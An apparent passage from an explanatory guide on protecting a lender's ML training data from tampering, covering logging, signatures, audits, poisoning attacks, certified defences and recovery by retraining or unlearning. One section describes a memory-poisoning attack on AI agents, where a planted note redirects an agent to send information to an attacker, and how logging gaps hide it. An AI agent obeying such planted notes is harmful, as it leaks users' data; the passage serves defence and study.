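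Trusted hardware normally reports only the software that was loaded at startup. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a library while the program runs, the original report remains valid. A later system, EVOLVE, also checks the program's writes to memory and records any violation. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) found that EVOLVE made the average request 7% slower for decision trees and slightly more than doubled the time for small neural networks. The largest increase was under 2 milliseconds. The tests covered only predictions from finished models, so they don't show how much the same checks would slow a cleaning script.

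Zero-knowledge proofs let someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. They are still slow, and the EVOLVE paper cites an overhead of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression.

The lender doesn't need most of this. Ordinary hashes and signatures on a 10-megabyte table take seconds and address its main risk, people who can already edit the data. Trusted hardware makes more sense if the lender doubts its cloud provider's staff or must convince an outsider who can't see the data.

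### Distributed ledgers

In a distributed ledger, several organisations each hold a copy of the same record. In a blockchain, the best-known kind, each block of entries contains the hash of the previous block, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without creating a mismatch with the other copies. FG-Trac puts its logs in a Merkle tree and publishes only the root on a blockchain. The logs are stored elsewhere, and the lender couldn't recover them from the root if they were lost.

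This protects the root from tampering by anyone, including the lender's own managers. But the lender can get nearly the same protection, without special software, by sending the root to an outside auditor every night. A private blockchain run entirely by the lender would add almost no protection, since the same administrators could rewrite every copy. Chen and colleagues compared training with and without their whole system, so we can't tell from their results whether the blockchain was worth adding.

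A ledger is more useful when several organisations share data and none trusts another to keep the record, as might be the case for ten banks pooling fraud reports. It still protects entries only after somebody submits them. If the lender publishes a root once a night, an attacker has up to a day to alter both the data and the logs, and Chen and colleagues say that FG-Trac doesn't deal with operators who suppress logging before that point.

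### Gaps in the record

Detection becomes much harder if even one kind of event is missing from the log. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) studied attacks on AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Some agents store notes for later use, and an attacker can plant a false one. For example, the note might give the attacker's email address as a colleague's, so that the agent later retrieves it and sends information to the attacker.

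Leong's detector searches the agent's log for a retrieval followed by a message. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, it flagged all 39 attacks in which the agent retrieved the note through a logged tool. When other software inserted the note directly into the model's input, the log contained no retrieval, and the detector flagged none of 57 attacks. Logging those insertions too would make the retrieval visible to the detector.

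The lender's log could have the same gap if it records every edit to the loan table but not the job that copies features to the live store. Someone could alter the live features through that job, and an auditor who read the whole log would find no record of the change.

Even a complete log doesn't distinguish attacks from ordinary work. Honest agents also follow the pattern of looking up an address and then sending a message. In Leong's main test, the detector wrongly flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of alarms would be real. The current version of the study withdraws an earlier recommendation to use this pattern as a first filter. The lender's change log has the same weakness, because most label corrections are honest.

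### False data with valid signatures

Hashing can't detect a value that was already false when it was first hashed. If a branch employee records a friend's default as repaid before the lender first hashes the table, every later check will confirm that the label hasn't changed. Similarly, the NSA guidance says that content credentials, which are signed details of a picture's origin and edits, help people judge whether the picture is authentic but can't establish that what it shows is true. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that poisoned or biased data in a valid format would also pass their platform's checks.

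A signature on a correction shows only that somebody used the analyst's key, and a second signature shows only that somebody used the approver's. The correction may still be dishonest. Both people may have taken a bribe, or the approver may have signed 300 changes without reading them. The lender needs the applicants' documents and bank statements to find out whether the new values are right.

A transformation can be unfair even if it is properly recorded and verified. The lender could approve the earlier rule that drops borrowers with short credit histories, sign the inputs and reproduce the output exactly on another machine, and the rule would still remove 40% of group B's loans from the data but only 10% of group A's. Whoever approves a change to the script should therefore first see how many rows it removes from each group and how it changes SPD and EOD.

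## Detecting tampering and repairing the model

Signatures can't reveal values that were false before the lender signed them, or values that somebody changed where the lender kept no record. To find those, the lender has to test the data. Each test checks for a particular kind of trace, so it can miss tampering that leaves a different kind.

### What each check catches and misses

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
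|---|---|---|
| Schema rules | Impossible values, such as a negative income | False values within the permitted range |
| Distribution tests between versions | Changes big enough to shift a column or a group's rate | A few edits, or edits that cancel out |
| Group shares after each operation | A join or filter that removes more of one group | Changed labels, which leave the shares as they were |
| Random audit against source records | Any false value in a sampled row | Rare changes outside the sample, false source records |
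| Outlier removal | Extreme values | False rows that look ordinary |
| Robust training | Rows that fit the model badly | False rows close to the true ones |

Schema rules are the easiest check, and they catch more if they compare columns. For example, the lender could require every loan marked "defaulted" to have an unpaid balance. This would catch an analyst who relabeled a paid-off loan as "defaulted" but forgot to change the balance, though not one who could edit both.

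A row-by-row comparison with yesterday's table finds every edit to loans that were already in it. The lender therefore needs distribution tests mainly for new loans, which have no earlier version. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice for numeric columns, compares the share of borrowers below each income level in two sets of loans and measures the largest gap. With 500 new loans and 9,500 old ones, it raises an alarm at the usual 5% significance level only if that gap exceeds about 6.2 percentage points. Falsifying 20 of the new incomes can't change the share of new borrowers below any income level by more than 4 points, even if the attacker sets all 20 to zero.

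Slow tampering is easier to detect over a longer period. If 100 of each month's new loans belong to group B and 60% are normally repaid, the monthly repayment rate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. An attacker who changes five labels a month from "repaid" to "defaulted" lowers the rate to 55%, a drop that could easily be chance in a single month. Over ten months the standard error shrinks to about 1.55 points, so the same drop is 3.2 standard errors. The drop could still have a cause other than tampering, such as rising unemployment.

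Some tools check the preparation script while it runs. The open-source library mlinspect tracks each group's share of the rows through every operation. In the earlier example where 300 of group B's loans disappeared in a join, the group's share would fall from 20% to 17.5% at that step, and the tool would flag the join. If somebody relabelled the 300 loans instead, the share would stay at 20% and this check would miss the change.

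### Auditing a random sample

An auditor can compare a random sample of rows with bank statements and original applications. If K of the table's N rows are false and the auditor checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b rows from a. For 50 false rows among the lender's 10,000 and a sample of 300, this is about 78%. Each false row has a 97% chance of escaping the sample, so all 50 escape with a probability of roughly 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. To raise the chance of detection to 95%, the auditor would have to check about 580 rows.

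A clean sample does not rule out tampering. If all 300 sampled rows are correct, the lender can be 95% confident only that the table has fewer than about 100 false rows.

The lender can detect tampering much more easily if it has a specific suspicion. If somebody has turned 50 of group B's repaid loans into defaults, the group has 850 recorded defaults, and checking 50 of those would find at least one false one about 96% of the time. Checking only group B's defaults would miss tampering anywhere else, so the lender should keep some of its checks random. The auditor should also freeze the table before drawing the sample. Otherwise, an insider who learned which loans were in the sample could correct them before the check.

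### Stealthy attacks on robust training

Robust training methods are meant to limit the influence of false rows without anyone checking them by hand. TRIM, described earlier, keeps the rows that fit the model best. Huber regression keeps every row but gives large errors less weight, and SEVER removes rows that pull the model unusually hard in one direction. These methods all work best when false rows differ clearly from genuine ones.

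*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, from January 2026, describes an attacker who avoids standing out. The attacker chooses false rows to maximise

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

where damage is the model's error on validation data and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. The risk is lowest for false rows about one typical error above or below the clean model's prediction.

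Suppose the lender also trains a model to set interest rates, and it predicts 12% for a certain kind of borrower, with a typical error of 2 points. A false row with a rate of 14% looks like many genuine rows. The attacker can still shift the average by putting every false row on the same side of the prediction, because genuine rows fall on both sides and their errors roughly cancel out. If 20% of the rows for these borrowers are false and all show 14%, the average rises from 12% to 12.4%.

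The researchers tested the attack on four datasets, including interest rates from the lending platform Lending Club, with false rows making up as much as 45% of the training data. They measured how much each defence reduced the model's error compared with no defence:

gain = (error without defence − error with defence) / error without defence

At α = 0.1, most defences had a negative gain, so the lender would have done better without them. Even at α = 1, some helped only when fewer than about 15% of the rows were false. In a separate artificial example, TRIM began to miss false rows at about 24%, although the researchers had given it the number of false rows. They suggest that so many false rows pull the model towards themselves, leaving the genuine rows with the larger errors.

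The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, did better than most others once more than 20% to 30% of rows were false. It discarded rows more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. If errors are normally distributed, about 62% of honest rows fall outside that range, so the lender could lose a lot of good data. The other filtering defences had a similar problem, because the researchers set them to reject 40% of rows regardless of how many were false.

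DUTI, which looks for the training rows most responsible for errors on a small trusted set, also did well on most of the data. It did poorly on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted rows, compared with 101 for the Lending Club data. This is another reason for the lender to check a few hundred loans against bank statements.

The experiments scaled all the data with the mean and standard deviation of the clean rows, and the researchers left attacks on scaling for later work. A lender that calculates the mean and standard deviation from its own table, including the false rows, could get worse results than the experiments did.

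### Defences designed for one attack

Beta poisoning combines several real examples of one class into a new example and gives it the other class's label. At the lender, this would produce loans that look like typical repaid loans but carry the label "defaulted". The false rows lie near the middle of the repaid loans, so a filter that removes extreme values would keep them. They also tend to lie close together, so a defender can look for clusters of them.

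Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, tested four defences:

- The proximity defence flags a row if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is very small.
- The mean distance defence flags a row if it is too close to the average of the opposite class.
- The clustering defence also measures distance to that average, but lets an algorithm find the group of suspiciously close rows.
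- The neighbourhood defence flags a row if its nearest 10% of rows mostly have one label and its nearest 20% mostly have the other.

The experiments used pairs of classes from standard image datasets, such as handwritten 4s and 6s, with a poisoning rate of 20%. In the table, precision is the share of flagged rows that were false, and recall is the share of false rows that the defence flagged.

| Defence | Digits: precision, recall | CIFAR-10: precision, recall | CIFAR-100: precision, recall |
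|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96.6% |
| Mean distance | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 98.3%, 98.3% |
| Clustering | 100%, 100% | 95.2%, 100% | 100%, 98.3% |
| Neighbourhood | 54.5%, 100% | 61.9%, 98.0% | 39.3%, 95.0% |

The perfect scores are a best case. Gulciftci and Gursoy compared the defences at their most accurate settings, which they could find because they knew which rows were false. The proximity defence worked best with a distance limit between 3 and 5. A lower limit missed false rows, and a higher one flagged honest rows. The lender wouldn't know where to set this limit, and Gulciftci and Gursoy expect the defence to work less well when honest rows are densely packed, as similar loans might be.

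Precision would also drop if false rows were rarer. On the digits, the neighbourhood defence flagged about 21% of the honest rows. At that rate, it would flag more than 2,100 honest loans in a table with 50 false ones.

### Attackers who know the defence

Neither study tested an attacker who knew which defence the victim used. In the January 2026 study, the attacker knew the training data, the features and the model, but designed the false rows against an undefended model. An attacker who also knew TRIM's rule could probably do more damage, so the negative gains are not a worst case. But the researchers note that attacks on a specific defence can be very hard to compute, because the boundary between accepted and rejected rows may have a complicated shape.

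Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade their defences for future work. An attacker who knew the proximity limit could try spreading the false rows further apart. That might make the rows less harmful, but how much less is unknown. Testing such attacks matters because some of the image-scaling detectors discussed earlier fell from near-perfect accuracy to little better than guessing once the attacker adapted.

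### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence comes with a proof that holds for any attack up to a certain size, including one by somebody who knows exactly how the defence works. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a proof in three steps:

1. Calculate a hash from each row and use it to assign the row to one of k separate parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
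3. Ask every model for a prediction and return the most common answer.

Adding or deleting a row changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result survives

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

insertions or deletions, rounded down. Levine and Feizi subtract one more vote before halving if the runner-up would win a tie.

Suppose the lender trains 101 models, and 70 vote to approve an applicant while 31 vote to refuse. The approval will stand after any 19 insertions or deletions. In the worst case, each one switches a vote, so 19 leave the count at 51 to 50 and a twentieth could reverse the decision.

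The approval survives only 9 edits because an edit counts as a deletion plus an insertion. The new row may have a different hash and go into another part, so one edit can change two votes. The lender could avoid this by calculating the hash from the loan number alone. Changing an income or a label would then leave the loan in the same part, and the approval would survive 19 such edits. An edit to the loan number would still count as two changes.

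The lender can calculate the margin from a table that somebody may already have altered. If the table differs from the clean one by at most 19 insertions and deletions, the procedure would have given the same answer on the clean table. That answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only the effect of tampering.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, unless the trigger can fool the models without any poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi sort the rows in each part and fix the random seed to make training repeatable. This also stops an attacker from gaining anything by reordering the stored rows.

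### The cost in accuracy

More models can give a larger margin, but each model has less data to learn from. The last column of the table below gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote is still guaranteed to be correct for half the test images.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
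| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On the harder image sets, extra models reduced both accuracy and protection. If the lender used 101 models, each would learn from about 99 loans, including only about 8 defaults from group B. The lender should therefore compare the groups' error rates before adopting this defence.

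If an attacker can change only labels, every model can learn from all the features, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi's version for this case withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, and the vote was 89.0% accurate. It would suit a lender that trusts its applications but not its repayment system.

Later methods are designed to get more protection from the same data. *Finite Aggregation*, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each row to train several models, assigning rows to models in a fixed pattern. There may not be much room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection when used with the most data-efficient training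 algorithm.

### How shared preparation breaks the guarantee

The proof depends on each row affecting only one model. If the lender scales incomes with the minimum and maximum of the whole table before dividing it, one false income of 20,000,000 changes the scaled incomes in all 101 parts. Every model could then change its vote, so the margin of 39 would no longer guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

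Feature selection on the whole table causes the same problem. Suppose the filter keeps columns whose correlation with repayment is above 0.05, and a useful column has a correlation of 0.0501. One altered row could push that column below the cut-off, and all 101 models would lose it. Filling missing incomes with the mean of the whole table also lets one row affect many parts.

It is easy to calculate scaling constants from the entire training set by mistake when a model trains on only a small part of it. Levine and Feizi found this error in the code they started from and corrected it by calculating the constants separately for each part.

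The lender would do better to use fixed scaling constants and a fixed list of columns, approved in advance, because features selected from 99 loans would depend heavily on chance. It also has to count all the changes present in the data when the rows enter the parts. If a false loan causes the duplicate filter to delete a true one, that counts as two changes, even though the attacker added only one row.

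### Finding and repairing the altered stage

Once an audit or test finds tampering, the lender should work in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the current tables, scripts, settings, models, live features and logs to storage that no suspect can write to, and suspend any automatic deletion.
2. Cut off the attacker by revoking the credentials and permissions that could have made the change. Return to the last trusted model or have staff make the decisions.
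3. Start from the last verified version of the data and re-run each stage with the approved code and settings until a result differs from the stored one.
4. Restore the true data and reapply the legitimate changes made since.
5. Retrain the model, repeating every step that used the false data.
6. Test the new model on protected loans, separately for each group.

The lender should save a copy of a false label before correcting it, because the correction can destroy the evidence of who changed the label and how.

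The third step shows where to look. If the cleaned table matches the re-run but 300 labels in the training table differ, the change happened between the two tables, probably where the script joins the loans to their repayments. If a stage's stored output is wrong although its inputs were right, somebody changed the code, the settings or the output. If the inputs were already wrong, the lender has to check earlier stages.

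When re-running takes hours, the lender can start with the middle nightly version and keep halving the range. This finds the first altered version among 30 in at most five re-runs, as long as the change stayed in place. An attacker who altered the table for one night and then restored it would escape this search, so the lender should also compare the saved versions row by row.

Restoring last month's table would remove this month's genuine loans. The lender has to check those loans and the approved corrections against source documents, then add them again. If it has no clean version, it has to rebuild the affected rows from the documents or leave out the whole suspect data source.

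If the false rows also changed the scaling constants, the selected columns or the penalty strength, the lender has to redo those as well as refit the model's weights. The gaps between groups should then return to roughly their earlier levels. If they don't, some false data may remain. The lender should also re-score everyone who applied while the tampered model was in use and reconsider any refusals that change.

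### Retraining and machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training rows from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. It might appeal to a company whose model took months to train, but the evidence that it removes the effects of poisoning is poor.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples, which a real victim would rarely have. No method removed the effects of every type of attack they tried, and success also depended on the task. They conclude that these methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

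Researchers have also devised a test of whether unlearning has removed the influence of training data from a model. Before training, the tester adds faint random noise to some examples and records it. The noise barely affects the model's accuracy but leaves a trace in its weights. After unlearning, the tester measures how the model's loss responds to small changes in the original examples and compares this response with the recorded noise. If unlearning has removed the noise's influence, the two should be unrelated on average. A company could use this test to check an unlearning method before it needs to use it.

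Results vary even for simple attacks. *MUBox* (2025) reports that one method kept a model accurate on CIFAR-10 when it had to unlearn 2,500 mislabelled images, but not 5,000.

Often the victim has found only some of the false data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* by altering training pictures and revealing between 10% and 100% of the altered ones. When the altered pictures made up 1% of the training data, deleting 80% of them and retraining from scratch failed to remove the harm, because the remaining fifth taught the new model the same errors. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that retraining isn't the ideal standard when unknown false data remains.

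Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parts of a model that are unusually important for the known false examples, did better than retraining in some of these tests. It removed a backdoor when Goel and colleagues revealed only 10% of the poisoned pictures, but made the model noticeably less accurate overall. It failed completely when the attacker had instead swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Schoepf and Foster (2024) later adapted the method in *Potion* and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

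A random audit may find too few false rows even for this. Checking 3% of the lender's table finds about 3% of the false rows on average, well below the 10% in the successful backdoor test.

In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) present a method for repairing a model when the company no longer has its training data. The method uses a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption to work out how to correct the model's weights. They report that it nearly eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. But the company has to know what kind of corruption affected the model, and a lender that has only noticed a drop in approvals may not know that.

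Deleting or unlearning edited rows also discards the genuine loans behind them. In the earlier example, 300 false defaults lowered group B's repayment rate to 45%. Removing those rows raises the rate only to 52.9%, because 900 of the remaining 1,700 loans are marked as repaid. Correcting the labels restores it to 60%. Even if the lender finds only 240 of the false labels, correcting them raises the rate to 57%, while deleting those rows raises it to 51.1%.

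The lender should therefore restore the true values and retrain, which takes little time with 10,000 rows. A company with a very large model might use unlearning to reduce the harm while it prepares to retrain, provided it tests the result against the original attack. The company still needs to retrain if the attack continues to work, the unlearned model is too inaccurate, or the company can't tell what the attacker was trying to do.
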